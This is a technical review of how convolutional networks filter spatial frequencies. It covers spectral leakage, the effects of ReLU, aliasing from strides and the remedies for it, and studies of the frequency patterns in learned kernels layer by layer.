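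with equality for a Gaussian window around a complex wave. The half-peak formula for Gabor filters shows what this costs in pixels. If the band is to be one octave wide, the window's $\sigma$ must be 0.56 times the period of the preferred grating. Cutting the window off at $2\sigma$ on each side leaves room for about two and a quarter cycles. For a period of 6 pixels the kernel must then be some 14 pixels wide, and even for a period of 3 it needs about 7. No grating on a pixel grid is fine enough to complete two and a quarter cycles within three pixels.

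Theorists have also linked small kernels to a training bias towards high frequencies, but the limit here holds however the weights came about.

### Spectral leakage

Even a large kernel can pass frequencies far outside its intended band. Cutting off a sinusoid at the kernel's edge multiplies it by a rectangular window, equal to 1 inside the kernel and 0 outside. Multiplying in the image means convolving in frequency, so the ripples in the rectangle's transform spread into the kernel's frequency response and let those frequencies through. Engineers call this spectral leakage.

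A sine with a period of 4 pixels, cut to seven pixels, has the weights 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1. The magnitude of its response is $4|\cos 2u\,\sin u|$, which peaks at a period of 4 pixels, as intended. It falls to zero at a period of 8 and rises again to 27 percent of the peak at a period of 15.

*Spectral Leakage and Rethinking the Kernel Size in CNNs* (Tomen and van Gemert, 2021) proposed a standard remedy from signal processing, the Hamming window. It multiplies each weight by a factor that declines smoothly from 1 at the centre of the kernel to 0.09 at the edge. The window also widens the main band, so it works best on a larger kernel. For the same sine on eleven pixels, a Hamming window cuts the response at a period of 15 to under 5 percent of the peak, and the main band is nearly as narrow as before. On seven pixels, the response there is still 27 percent of the peak, because the wider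 main band covers that frequency.

Their first experiment tested whether training would taper the kernels on its own. They trained a single convolutional layer, followed by ReLU and averaging, to predict the Fourier magnitudes of 32×32 images made from three random gratings. With ordinary 7×7 kernels, the layer predicted energy at frequencies that the images did not contain. These kernels kept their abrupt edges even though this leakage directly increased the training loss. Windowed 11×11 kernels suppressed most of the leakage and reached a lower error, though the larger kernel accounts for part of the improvement.

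The window also made classifiers more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of an ordinary six-layer network fell from 84.9 to 81.3 percent when its kernels grew from 5×5 to 9×9. With the window, the same change raised accuracy from 85.8 to 86.6 percent. On ImageNet, Tomen and van Gemert put windowed 7×7 kernels into six ResNet and VGG networks (VGG is an older design of plain stacked convolutions). These networks were 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the standard versions and 0.8 to 2.3 points more accurate than versions with unwindowed 7×7 kernels.

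Less leakage is only one possible reason for these gains. The window also keeps weights near the border small, which is a form of regularisation, and makes the rows of the convolution matrix more nearly orthogonal. The seven-pixel sine suggests that a window on a 7×7 kernel can lose as much selectivity as it gains. One result on MNIST digits, which have little high-frequency content, does favour a frequency explanation. Most networks gained nothing from the window on the original digits, but it produced a clear gain when the digits were shrunk to 14×14 pixels, which raises the share of high frequencies.

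### How stacked layers combine

Two convolutions in succession, with nothing in between, amount to one convolution whose frequency response is the product of the two. The blur $[1,2,1]/4$ followed by the second derivative $[1,-2,1]$ gives the kernel $[1,0,-2,0,1]/4$, with the response

$$\frac{1+\cos u}{2}\,(2\cos u-2)=-\sin^2u.$$

The low-pass and high-pass kernels combine into a bandpass kernel. It responds most strongly to a period of 4 pixels and half as strongly to periods of 2.7 and 8 pixels, so its band spans 1.6 octaves. The three-weight first derivative has a wider band, 2.3 octaves.

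Repeating the pair four times gives $\sin^8u$, which narrows the band to periods between 3.2 and 5.4 pixels. The equivalent single kernel is 17 pixels wide, so the uncertainty principle still holds, but the network achieves this selectivity by stacking small kernels instead of using a large one. Stacking has a drawback that a single large kernel lacks. If one layer blocks a frequency completely, no later convolution can restore it.

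Along a row, two stacked layers with three-weight kernels can produce any five-weight kernel, because a real polynomial of degree four always factors into two real quadratics. This fails in two dimensions because two 3×3 kernels have 18 weights together, too few to produce every 5×5 kernel, which has 25. Layers with many channels avoid this limit by summing the combined kernels from many such pairs.

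Channels also change what a frequency response is. At each frequency, the sum over input channels amounts to a matrix multiplying the vector of their amplitudes, $\hat X(u,v)$:

$$\hat Y(u,v)=M(u,v)\,\hat X(u,v),\qquad M_{o,c}(u,v)=\hat K_{o,c}(u,v).$$

Two layers multiply the vector by $M_2(u,v)M_1(u,v)$. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, proved that a convolutional network without nonlinear steps has this form. Each frequency passes through its own chain of matrices until the final linear layer adds the results. Their network has no biases or strides, and its kernels are as large as the image. A small kernel is the special case in which the outer weights are zero.

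At each frequency, the layer applies a matrix to the channels instead of multiplying by a single number, so its response depends on how the input is spread over the channels. For example, if a unit blurs the red channel and subtracts an equally blurred green channel, a grey grating produces no output at any frequency because its red and green are equal. A coarse red-green grating passes almost unchanged.

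Channels can also partly cancel each other when a later layer combines them. If one unit applies a narrow Gaussian blur and another a wide one, a unit in the next layer can subtract one output from the other to form a difference of Gaussians, which is a bandpass filter. Examining kernels one at a time can miss such combinations. The singular values of $M(u,v)$ account for them, since they give the largest and smallest factors by which the layer can scale a vector of channel amplitudes at frequency $(u,v)$.

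### What rectification does to a grating

ReLU breaks this chain of matrices. It amounts to averaging a signal with its absolute value: $\max(0,x)=(x+|x|)/2$. Applied to a cosine, it gives

$$\max(0,\cos\theta)=\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos\theta+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\theta-\frac{2}{15\pi}\cos4\theta+\cdots$$

Rectifying a grating $\cos\theta$ gives $\tfrac12\cos\theta + \tfrac12|\cos\theta|$. The first term is the original grating at half its amplitude. The second repeats twice per cycle, so it contains only a constant and even multiples of the original frequency. The constant is 0.32, and the components at two and four times the original frequency have amplitudes of 0.21 and 0.04.

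The constant term that ReLU produces lets a network measure how much of a frequency band an image contains. A bandpass kernel that blocks zero frequency turns a grating of amplitude $A$ into one of amplitude $A|\hat K|$, whose average over the image is zero. After ReLU, the average is $A|\hat K|/\pi$, whatever the phase of the stripes. Averaging over a small neighbourhood instead of the whole image gives a local measure of contrast in the band.

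Averaging the square of the kernel's output would measure energy exactly, because the average is $A^2|\hat K|^2/2$ for a single grating and the energies of different gratings add. The average after ReLU is more loosely related to energy. It is 0.45 times the standard deviation of the kernel's output for a single grating and 0.40 times for a random texture with normally distributed output. An isolated edge produces a few large values among many near zero, so its average is even lower for the same energy. Rectification thus provides some of the sensitivity to alignment needed to distinguish an edge from a texture with the same power spectrum.

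For example, in a photograph of a person in a finely striped shirt against a plain wall, a bandpass kernel tuned to the stripes, followed by ReLU and a blur, gives a channel that is bright over the shirt and dark over the wall. In this channel, the shirt's outline is a step made up mostly of low frequencies. A low-pass or edge-finding kernel in the next layer can respond to that step even if the shirt and wall have the same mean brightness in the photograph. In that case, the information came entirely from the photograph's high frequencies.

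Rectification also mixes gratings that appear together. For example, two gratings at 0.40 and 0.45 cycles per pixel produce new frequencies, including their difference, 0.05 cycles per pixel.

A network with ReLU has no fixed frequency response. A unit with a negative bias gives no output for a faint grating and a strong output for a bold one, so its gain depends on amplitude as well as frequency. In *Diagnosing Convolutional Neural Networks using their Spectral Response*, Stamatescu and McDonnell (2018) linearised the network around a particular image to deal with this. They computed the gradient of an output with respect to the pixels and took its Fourier transform.

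A single Gaussian blur followed by ReLU illustrates the method. Where the ReLU is active, the result is the Gaussian's low-pass response, and where it is inactive, the response is zero at every frequency. The method also measures a full classifier's frequency sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when a small grating of a given frequency is added to the input image. The result holds near that image and can differ for another.

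### Stride and aliasing

After a stride of 2, a grating with 0.4 cycles per pixel has 0.8 cycles per new sample. This is above the Nyquist limit, so its samples are identical to those of a grating with 0.2 cycles per new sample. A grating with 0.1 cycles per original pixel also has 0.2 cycles per new sample after the stride, so the two original gratings can no longer be distinguished in that channel.

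For an $N\times N$ channel, Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, write the transform after the stride as an average of four frequencies from before it:

$$\hat X'(u,v)=\tfrac14\left[\hat X(u,v)+\hat X(u+\tfrac N2,v)+\hat X(u,v+\tfrac N2)+\hat X(u+\tfrac N2,v+\tfrac N2)\right].$$

The strides of successive layers multiply. A classifier that reduces a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid has a total stride of 32, so the last grid can directly represent frequencies only up to 1/64 of a cycle per image pixel. Finer detail can reach that grid only as rectified energy or as an alias.

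*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists subsampling, max pooling and ReLU as sources of aliasing in convolutional networks. ReLU causes aliasing because it creates harmonics that can exceed the Nyquist limit of 0.5 cycles per pixel. For a grating at 0.3 cycles per pixel, ReLU produces a second harmonic at 0.6, which appears at 0.4 on the pixel grid.

The main practical consequence is that a network's output can change when the image moves by a pixel. This shift changes each grating's phase by an amount that depends on its frequency. If two gratings differ in frequency by half a cycle per pixel, their phase changes differ by half a turn, so their aliased sum can be large before the shift and small after it.

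*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example of how a one-pixel shift can change the output of max pooling. Maximum pooling over pairs, with a stride of 2, turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The average doubles from 0.5 to 1, so the shift changes the input even to a classifier that uses only averages.

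The convolution theorem explains the jump. Taking the maximum at every position gives the repeating pattern 0, 1, 1, 1, which has a mean of 0.75 and a component of amplitude 0.25 at half a cycle per pixel. A stride of 2 turns that component into a constant, which adds to the mean or subtracts from it depending on which pixels the stride keeps.

### How much aliasing matters in classifiers

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested networks trained on ImageNet by taking a random crop from each of 1,000 photographs and moving it diagonally by one pixel. The predicted class changed for 5 to 14 percent of images, depending on the network and software package. When they instead shrank each photograph and moved it within a black frame, the predicted class changed for 11 to 29 percent.

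Azulay and Weiss also proved that if a channel contains no frequency above the Nyquist limit set by the stride, the values the stride keeps determine those it discards, and the average over the channel does not change when the image moves. Trained networks did not meet this condition. Classifiers that Azulay and Weiss attached to early layers changed their answer for fewer than 5 percent of one-pixel shifts, and the rate rose with depth.

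Training on randomly shifted crops made the networks stable mainly for images like those in the training set, which tend to show the object large and centred. Predictions hardly ever changed for the most typical test images, but changed almost 30 percent of the time for the least typical ones. Aliasing makes instability possible, and the training data seem to determine which images it affects.

Ribeiro and Schön asked whether networks learn to remove high frequencies before each stride. They examined a 34-layer ResNet at its seven downsampling points and counted a frequency as contributing if its magnitude exceeded a tenth of the largest. About half of the components after downsampling contained an alias, usually mixed with other frequencies. The proportion was almost the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

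A layer can preserve information despite aliasing because it has many channels. In a second experiment, Ribeiro and Schön trained a smaller ResNet to tell apart 400 gratings of different frequencies. It reached 99.2 percent accuracy although more than half of its internal components were aliased. They attributed this to redundancy between channels, since adding channels improved accuracy on noisy gratings and adding depth did not.

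With a stride of 2, each output frequency mixes four input frequencies from each channel. Three colour channels therefore give 12 unknown amplitudes, and a first layer with 64 units supplies 64 equations, which can be enough to recover them. In later layers, a ResNet typically doubles the channels when it halves the grid, which gives half as many equations as unknowns, so some information must be lost. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) develops this view for one-dimensional kernels and derives two training objectives that suppress aliasing and make the layer numerically more stable.

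Trained kernels also seem to limit the damage better than fixed ones. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) compares an ordinary ResNet with a version whose 3×3 kernels are fixed in advance. Both have side connections that use a 1×1 kernel with a stride of 2 and so skip three pixels in four. Blurring the input to these connections raised the fixed network's accuracy on photographs of flowers from 72.4 to 80.7 percent but made no significant difference to the trained network's accuracy.

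Accuracy may fall more on tasks that label every pixel. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports lower accuracy when a larger share of a channel's power lies above the new Nyquist limit. This is a correlation, and images full of fine detail are probably harder to segment for other reasons too.

### Blurring before the stride, and other remedies

The standard fix is to blur the signal with a low-pass filter before discarding samples. Zhang splits max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling, and puts the blur between them. For a strided convolution, Zhang computes the convolution and ReLU at every position, then blurs and subsamples. In the example above, a blur with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75 throughout for the shifted one. The values still differ, but both rows now average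 0.75.

A network's consistency is the share of images that keep their predicted class under a random shift. On ImageNet, blurs of two, three and five weights raised the consistency of a 50-layer ResNet by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively. They also raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring discards information. Doubling the number of layers raised accuracy by 1.2 points but consistency by only 0.6.

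When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small photographs in a black frame, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15 percent of predictions. They traced the remaining failures to the nonlinear steps. A blur before the stride guarantees a stable sum only if everything after it is linear. For example, blurring a row of zeros containing a single 1 with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives either 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, depending on the position of the 1. Both add up to 8, but if the next unit subtracts 5 from each value and applies ReLU, the first becomes 0, 0 and the second becomes 0, 1, 0.

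In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) therefore also addressed aliasing from the nonlinear steps. ReLU produces harmonics of unlimited frequency, so no finite grid can represent them all. A polynomial of degree $d$ produces frequencies only up to $d$ times the highest in its input. For a quadratic, it is enough to resample the channel on a grid 1.5 times finer, apply the polynomial, remove the high frequencies with a low-pass filter and return to the original grid. Some harmonics still alias on the finer grid, but only to frequencies that the filter removes.

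They built this into ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, along with an exact frequency cutoff before each stride and a modified normalisation step. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a method for whole-pixel shifts that needs less computation. A stride of 2 can start from any of four positions, each giving a different set of samples. The method keeps the set with the most energy, so the selection moves with the image.

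In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) extended the comparison to XCiT, a vision transformer. Vision transformers cut the image into patches, which is equivalent to a convolution with a stride equal to the patch size, so they alias too.

| Network and downsampling | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Same class after a whole-pixel shift (%) | Same class after a half-pixel shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
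| ConvNeXt, standard | 82.1 | 94.8 | 92.0 |
| ConvNeXt, highest-energy samples | 82.1 | 100.0 | 93.2 |
| ConvNeXt, alias-free | 81.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| XCiT-Small, standard | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| XCiT-Small, highest-energy samples | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

Choosing samples by energy fixes whole-pixel shifts but does little for ConvNeXt when the image moves by half a pixel, and shifts from a real camera are usually fractional. The alias-free ConvNeXt handles both kinds of shift, but it is about a point less accurate and takes five times as long to train. In the transformer, polynomial nonlinearities lowered accuracy considerably, so Michaeli and Soudry kept the usual nonlinearity, a smooth relative of ReLU, and applied it on a finer grid. The remaining aliasing reduced consistency by less than one percentage point.

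*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) tests VGG-based networks that use ordinary pooling and then average each channel over the whole image before classifying. Their accuracy still rises and falls periodically as the image moves, with peaks where the shift is a multiple of the pooling stride. Aliases of zero frequency would produce this pattern.

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) replaces subsampling with a projection onto smooth wave-like patterns in a Gaussian window. The patterns are centred on a reference point that moves with the image, so shifting the image does not change the coefficients. Predictions were 100 percent consistent under shifts on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and rotated digits.

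That guarantee, like those for the alias-free ConvNeXt and for choosing samples by energy, assumes that the image wraps around. When a camera turns slightly, new pixels come into view instead. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving a 224×224 crop within a larger photograph. At least one of the possible one-pixel moves changed the predicted class for 6.5 percent of images with DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels, and for 2.7 percent with the alias-free ConvNeXt.

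A stricter test checked which other photograph of the same class was closest to the test image in the network's internal representation. After a shift, the closest photograph changed for 38 percent of images with DINOv2 and 10 percent with the alias-free network. Removing aliasing therefore also helps under realistic shifts, but the image content at the border still changes.

Shifman and Weiss's remedy leaves the network unchanged. A fixed scoring function rates every possible smaller crop of the image, and the network receives only the highest-scoring one. After a small shift, the same crop usually scores highest again, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. With this step added to DINOv2, the nearest photograph changed for only about 5 percent of images, but accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 percent.

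## Frequencies passed by learned kernels, layer by layer

A trained classifier contains thousands or millions of kernels, and the calculation that gave the Laplacian's frequency response works for each one. Researchers began with the first layer because its kernels apply directly to red, green and blue pixels and can be viewed as small colour pictures. Deeper kernels apply to channels that don't correspond to colours, so they can't be viewed this way. Surveys of whole networks came later and relied on curve fitting, clustering and statistics.

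### Stripes and colours in the first layer

The first-layer kernels of AlexNet (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) detect edges, some of them in particular colours, and closely resemble Gabor filters, according to *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024). These kernels are 11 pixels wide, enough for a Gabor filter with a one-octave bandwidth at periods up to about 5 pixels.

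The first layer of InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, consists mainly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast units. The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs in which one kernel is the negative of the other, so their frequency responses have the same magnitude and opposite phase. After ReLU, one unit keeps the positive values of the filtered image and the other keeps the negative values, so the pair preserves the whole filtered image.

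The red, green and blue kernels of a first-layer unit together determine whether it responds to brightness or to colour. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altarac, 2025) compares these kernels in VGG16 (3×3) and ResNet50 (7×7). In most edge-detecting units the three kernels have the same orientation and sign, so the unit detects greyscale edges. In some units one kernel has the opposite sign, so the channels' responses to a grey edge largely cancel, and the unit responds to a colour transition such as yellow to blue.

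Newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt have a first layer that cuts the image into patches, and according to Babaiee and colleagues, this layer also learns Gabor-like filters. However, Guth and Ménard (2024) found in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* that kernels from the second layer onward share much the same statistical structure, while first-layer kernels differ, so the first layer is a poor guide to the others.

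### Fitting a windowed sinusoid to every kernel

A VGG16 layer that turns 512 channels into 512 new ones has 262,144 kernels of nine weights each. Babaiee and colleagues saw no pattern in random samples of such kernels. Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, had concluded the opposite after fitting a Gabor filter to each kernel. They expected a good fit in every layer because sinusoids are the eigenvectors of convolution, and a Gabor filter is a sinusoid restricted to a local window.

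Hadji and Wildes fitted an oriented bandpass filter to every kernel in AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16, adjusting the filter's horizontal and vertical centre frequencies and window width to minimise the squared error. They then recorded the root-mean-square (RMS) error per weight. Most errors were below 0.1, and the bulk were below 0.01. In AlexNet, the median was under 0.04 in layer one and under 0.02 in all later layers. For comparison, adding about 6 percent noise to an ideal filter produced an error of 0.04. Hadji and Wildes concluded that all three networks learn oriented bandpass filters in every convolutional layer.

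### Does a small error mean a good fit?

A 3×3 kernel has only nine weights, and the fitted filter has three adjustable parameters, or five if its amplitude and phase are also free. As a rough guide, a linear model with five free parameters matches on average five ninths of the energy (the sum of squared weights) in a kernel of random numbers, which leaves an RMS error of two thirds of the kernel's RMS weight. With three parameters, the error is about four fifths of the RMS weight. A fit to a small kernel is therefore evidence about training only if its error is well below these fractions.

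Hadji and Wildes give the errors in raw units and describe no scaling to the size of the weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues initialised AlexNet with random weights that had a standard deviation of 0.01. Predicting zero everywhere for such an untrained kernel gives an error of about 0.01, already below the 0.02 that counts as good. Training changes the size of the weights, but without knowing by how much, a reader cannot tell whether an error of 0.02 is small. The noise test does not help, because if noise of 6 percent gives an error of 0.04, the values of the ideal filter must spread over roughly 0.7. For a kernel whose weights are around 0.05, an error of 0.04 would mean that the fit had failed.

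The differences in error between layers could also come from the size of the weights. The errors dropped sharply after layer one in all three networks, and the layer-one errors were smallest for AlexNet and largest for VGG16. Hadji and Wildes suggest that AlexNet's larger first-layer kernels may explain this order. However, one standard initialisation gives weights a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit. In layer one, $n$ is 363 for AlexNet, 147 for ResNet50 and 27 for VGG16, so the standard deviations are 0.07, 0.12 and 0.27. VGG16's second layer has 576 inputs per unit, which gives 0.06. If trained weights roughly keep these proportions, unscaled errors would show the reported pattern even if every kernel fitted equally badly.

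Hadji and Wildes don't report the fitted centre frequencies or a baseline that fits the same filter to random kernels of matching size, though such a baseline would have resolved the question. Their model includes the Gaussian blur as the special case with a centre frequency of zero, so even an excellent fit does not establish that a kernel is bandpass.

The worst fits came from patternless or nearly flat kernels, and Hadji and Wildes attributed both to a failure of learning. But a flat kernel is a box blur, and training may have produced it for good reason. *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015) had earlier reported that trained kernels usually pass most frequencies. The uncertainty principle makes that unavoidable for kernels three pixels wide.

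### Low-frequency patterns in deeper layers

Any 3×3 kernel can be written exactly as a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns, without fitting a curve. Each pattern is the product of a column and a row, each chosen from the same three sequences: flat (1, 1, 1), first derivative (−1, 0, 1) and second derivative (1, −2, 1). In a kernel of random numbers, each pattern holds a ninth of the energy on average, which gives a baseline for judging learned kernels.

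| Pattern | Number of versions | Frequency response (magnitude, unscaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in both directions | 1 | $\lvert(1+2\cos u)(1+2\cos v)\rvert$, low-pass |
| First derivative across, flat along | 2 | $\lvert2\sin u\,(1+2\cos v)\rvert$, bandpass across |
| First derivative in both directions | 1 | $\lvert4\sin u\sin v\rvert$, diagonal gratings |
| Second derivative across, flat along | 2 | $\lvert(2-2\cos u)(1+2\cos v)\rvert$, high-pass across |
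| Second derivative across, first along | 2 | $\lvert(2-2\cos u)\,2\sin v\rvert$, fine detail |
| Second derivative in both directions | 1 | $(2-2\cos u)(2-2\cos v)$, strongest for the checkerboard |

In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) measured the energy in nine patterns of this kind in each of VGG11's eight convolutional layers, before and after training. On ImageNet, training moved the energy towards the low-frequency patterns in every layer but the first. On CIFAR-10, it did so only in layers 2 to 6.

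The exception at the end of the CIFAR-10 network probably arises because repeated pooling has reduced the 32×32 image to a 2×2 grid by layer 7, which leaves a 3×3 kernel almost nothing to filter. Guth and Ménard disregard the last two layers of the same architecture at this image size for that reason. The exception in layer 1 appears on both datasets and is consistent with the edge and colour detectors that people see there.

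Tomasini and colleagues studied how networks become insensitive to small deformations of an image. Kernels can blur their input, which discards the exact position of a feature, or the network can combine several channels whose kernels are, for instance, rotated copies of each other. To separate the two mechanisms, they randomly rewired the connections between the channels of successive layers without changing the kernels. The rewired networks still became less sensitive to deformations, relative to noise, from layer to layer, but by less than the originals. On CIFAR-10 the difference was largest in layers 1, 7 and 8, where the kernels had not become low-frequency. This supports the view that the low-frequency kernels in the other layers serve a function by blurring, rather than being failures of learning.

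They also trained networks to classify artificial images with two bright pixels by whether the distance between the pixels exceeded a threshold. Exact position is irrelevant to this task, and a blur of about the right width solves it. The kernels in layers 1 to 7 all became nearly flat, which suggests that the first layer's preference for edges depends on the task or the images.

Frija-Altarac applied the same kind of decomposition, there called the discrete cosine transform, to VGG16 and ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The box blur and the two first derivatives together made up 79 percent of the spectrum in VGG16 and 62 percent in ResNet50, compared with 33 percent in random kernels. After eight more epochs of training with kernels limited to these three patterns, the networks reached 94 and 92 percent of their original accuracy.

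When trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, VGG16 reached 73.0 percent accuracy with all nine patterns, 66.6 percent with only the three lowest-frequency patterns and 32.5 percent with only the box blur. With only the six finer patterns, it reached 53.5 percent, less than with the three coarse ones. Removing just the box blur lowered accuracy to 65.7 percent, about as much as removing all six finer patterns.

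Togawa and Jin'no (2025), in *Understanding convolutional neural networks through Z-transform*, measured frequency responses more directly. The Z-transform of a row of three weights is essentially the quadratic in $z$ that gave the frequency response of small kernels. They found that early layers of InceptionV3, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 capture high frequencies and deeper layers increasingly capture low ones. They also removed kernels and found that those that had large weights and captured low frequencies were critical for performance. Large weights matter in any kernel, so this result is weaker evidence for the importance of low frequencies than Frija-Altarac's comparison.

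### From antisymmetric to symmetric kernels

The kernels' symmetry changes along with the shift towards low frequencies. Frija-Altarac averages each kernel over its quarter-turn rotations and mirror images and calls the result the symmetric part. The remainder is the antisymmetric part. Blurs and Laplacians are purely symmetric, and the Sobel kernel is purely antisymmetric.

This definition of symmetry is stricter than the usual one. A detector for vertical bars, with the row 1, −2, 1 repeated three times, is its own mirror image, but half of its energy counts as antisymmetric because a quarter turn changes it. The symmetric part of a 3×3 kernel has only three free values (one for the centre, one for the sides and one for the corners), which leaves six of the nine dimensions for the antisymmetric part. Random kernels therefore tend to have more antisymmetric than symmetric energy before training.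 Frija-Altarac derives their exact distribution and calls a kernel antisymmetric if at least 75 percent of its energy is in the antisymmetric part, and symmetric if at most 25 percent is. By these cutoffs, about 40 percent of random kernels are antisymmetric, 57 percent mixed and 3 percent symmetric.

After training on ImageNet, the kernels in the early layers of VGG16 and ResNet50 were mainly antisymmetric, and those in the deeper layers were mainly symmetric. The result for the deeper layers is more striking, given the baseline. The count covers only the strongest tenth of the channels in the strongest tenth of the units, about one kernel in a hundred, on the assumption that weak kernels matter little.

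The antisymmetric part of a kernel always sums to zero, so it blocks uniform areas. A symmetric kernel can pass them, as a blur does, or block them, as the Laplacian does. The symmetry of kernels in the deep layers is therefore consistent with low-pass filtering but doesn't prove it. The large share of their energy in the box blur makes low-pass filtering more likely.

Frija-Altarac also found that a single unit's first-derivative kernels tend to share one orientation across channels, up to a reversal of sign. In VGG16, most of their weight falls on inputs from units with a similar orientation in the previous layer. This alignment keeps the signal from fading as it passes through the network. Ignoring ReLU, two horizontal derivatives in a row give $4\sin^2u$, which still passes vertical stripes well, but a horizontal derivative followed by a vertical one blocks both vertical and horizontal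 stripes.

### The same spatial patterns across networks

Guth and Ménard derived the patterns from the learned kernels. They trained VGG-11 on ImageNet with kernels of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7. For each layer, they computed the covariance between weights at different kernel positions across all pairs of channels. The eigenvectors of this covariance are the patterns that best summarise the layer's kernels, and the eigenvalues measure how much each pattern contributes.

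From layer two on, the leading eigenvectors looked alike in every layer and at every kernel size, except that they widened slightly with depth. They were also similar across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken ImageNet, and they appeared, slightly distorted, even when the network had to memorise random labels. A network whose only spatial filters were five of these patterns and their negatives, all frozen, recovered most of the ordinary accuracy by learning how to combine channels.

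This result is consistent with the shift towards low frequencies. The covariances of different layers have similar eigenvectors and differ mainly in their eigenvalues, so the layers use the same patterns in different proportions. Most of one layer's variance can lie in a blur and most of another's in first derivatives, which gives the two layers different frequency content.

For *CNN Filter DB* (2022), Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper gathered a far larger collection of over 1.4 billion 3×3 kernels from hundreds of trained networks covering many datasets, architectures and vision tasks. The kernels' distributions were again fairly similar across most of these groups. The most specialised kernels were in the last layers.

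The exact shape of the kernels may matter less than such regularities suggest. Guth and Ménard cite work by George Cazenavette and collaborators in which networks with frozen random spatial kernels performed about as well as usual once they had learned to mix channels. This is plausible because nine random 3×3 kernels almost always span the space of 3×3 kernels, so a weighted sum of their outputs can reproduce any 3×3 filter.

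### Depthwise kernels

A depthwise convolution applies one kernel to each channel and does not sum the results across channels. Each unit's spatial filter is therefore a single kernel instead of hundreds, which makes the patterns much easier to see. A separate 1×1 convolution mixes the channels afterwards. ConvNeXt and many other recent convolutional networks use this design, often with 7×7 kernels.

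Babaiee and colleagues collected over a million 7×7 kernels from trained networks. They subtracted each kernel's mean, scaled the result to unit length and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each kernel to a single number and then reconstructs it. The reconstructions fell into ten patterns. Most resembled either a difference of Gaussians with a bright or dark centre, or a derivative of one. The rest were shaped like a cross.

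A kernel counted as classified if its cosine similarity to some reconstruction was at least 0.7. By this criterion, 97 percent of the kernels were classified in the small ConvNeXt V2, 95 percent in the small ConvNeXt, 81 percent in HorNet and 57 percent in ConvMixer. The criterion is fairly loose, because a pattern with a similarity of 0.7 accounts for only half of a kernel's energy. Chance cannot explain the matches, though, because two random 7×7 kernels with their means removed have a typical similarity of about 0.14, which puts 0.7 nearly five standard deviations out. The clusters are therefore far stronger evidence of structure than a small fitting error on a kernel with nine weights.

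Subtracting the mean from a kernel's weights sets its response to uniform areas to zero, because that response is the sum of the weights. A Gaussian blur then has a negative surround and looks like a difference of Gaussians, so the clusters alone are not enough to tell whether a kernel is low-pass or bandpass. Babaiee and colleagues report the sums of the original weights separately. The sums for the first-derivative kernels centre on zero, as expected for bandpass kernels. The cross-shaped kernels have much larger sums, so they pass uniform areas.

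The mixture here also changes with depth. In ConvNeXt V2, kernels with a bright or dark centre dominate the early layers. Crosses become more common with depth as the other patterns decline, and they make up nearly all of the classified kernels in the last convolutional layer. Babaiee and colleagues do not know what causes the cross shape, but they approximate it as the sum of a vertical and a horizontal ridge. Such a kernel passes vertical and horizontal gratings over a broad range of frequencies and weakens most diagonal ones. EfficientNet, with 5×5 kernels, has far fewer crosses, so crosses are not a general feature of deep layers.

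Later work by the same group reduced the set further. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) describe a search that replaced the kernels of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with a shrinking list of candidates. Accuracy stayed stable until only eight remained. Four compare neighbouring positions in one direction at a very fine scale, two are wider first derivatives, one is a Gaussian blur, and one sharpens by subtracting a Laplacian of a Gaussian. With idealised mathematical versions of these eight in place of its learned kernels, the network was almost as accurate on ImageNet.

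Their measurements allow an estimate of the frequency band. The variance of the two wider derivatives is about twice as large across the edge as along it, as expected for the derivative of a Gaussian. Their spread corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 1.4 positions. The response $|u|e^{-\sigma^2u^2/2}$ peaks at a period of $2\pi\sigma$, or between 8 and 9 positions, and stays above half its peak for periods from about 4.5 to 27, a band of 2.6 octaves. A 7×7 kernel has room for a one-octave Gabor filter at a period of 3, but these kernels use the extra space for wider derivatives instead of narrower frequency bands.

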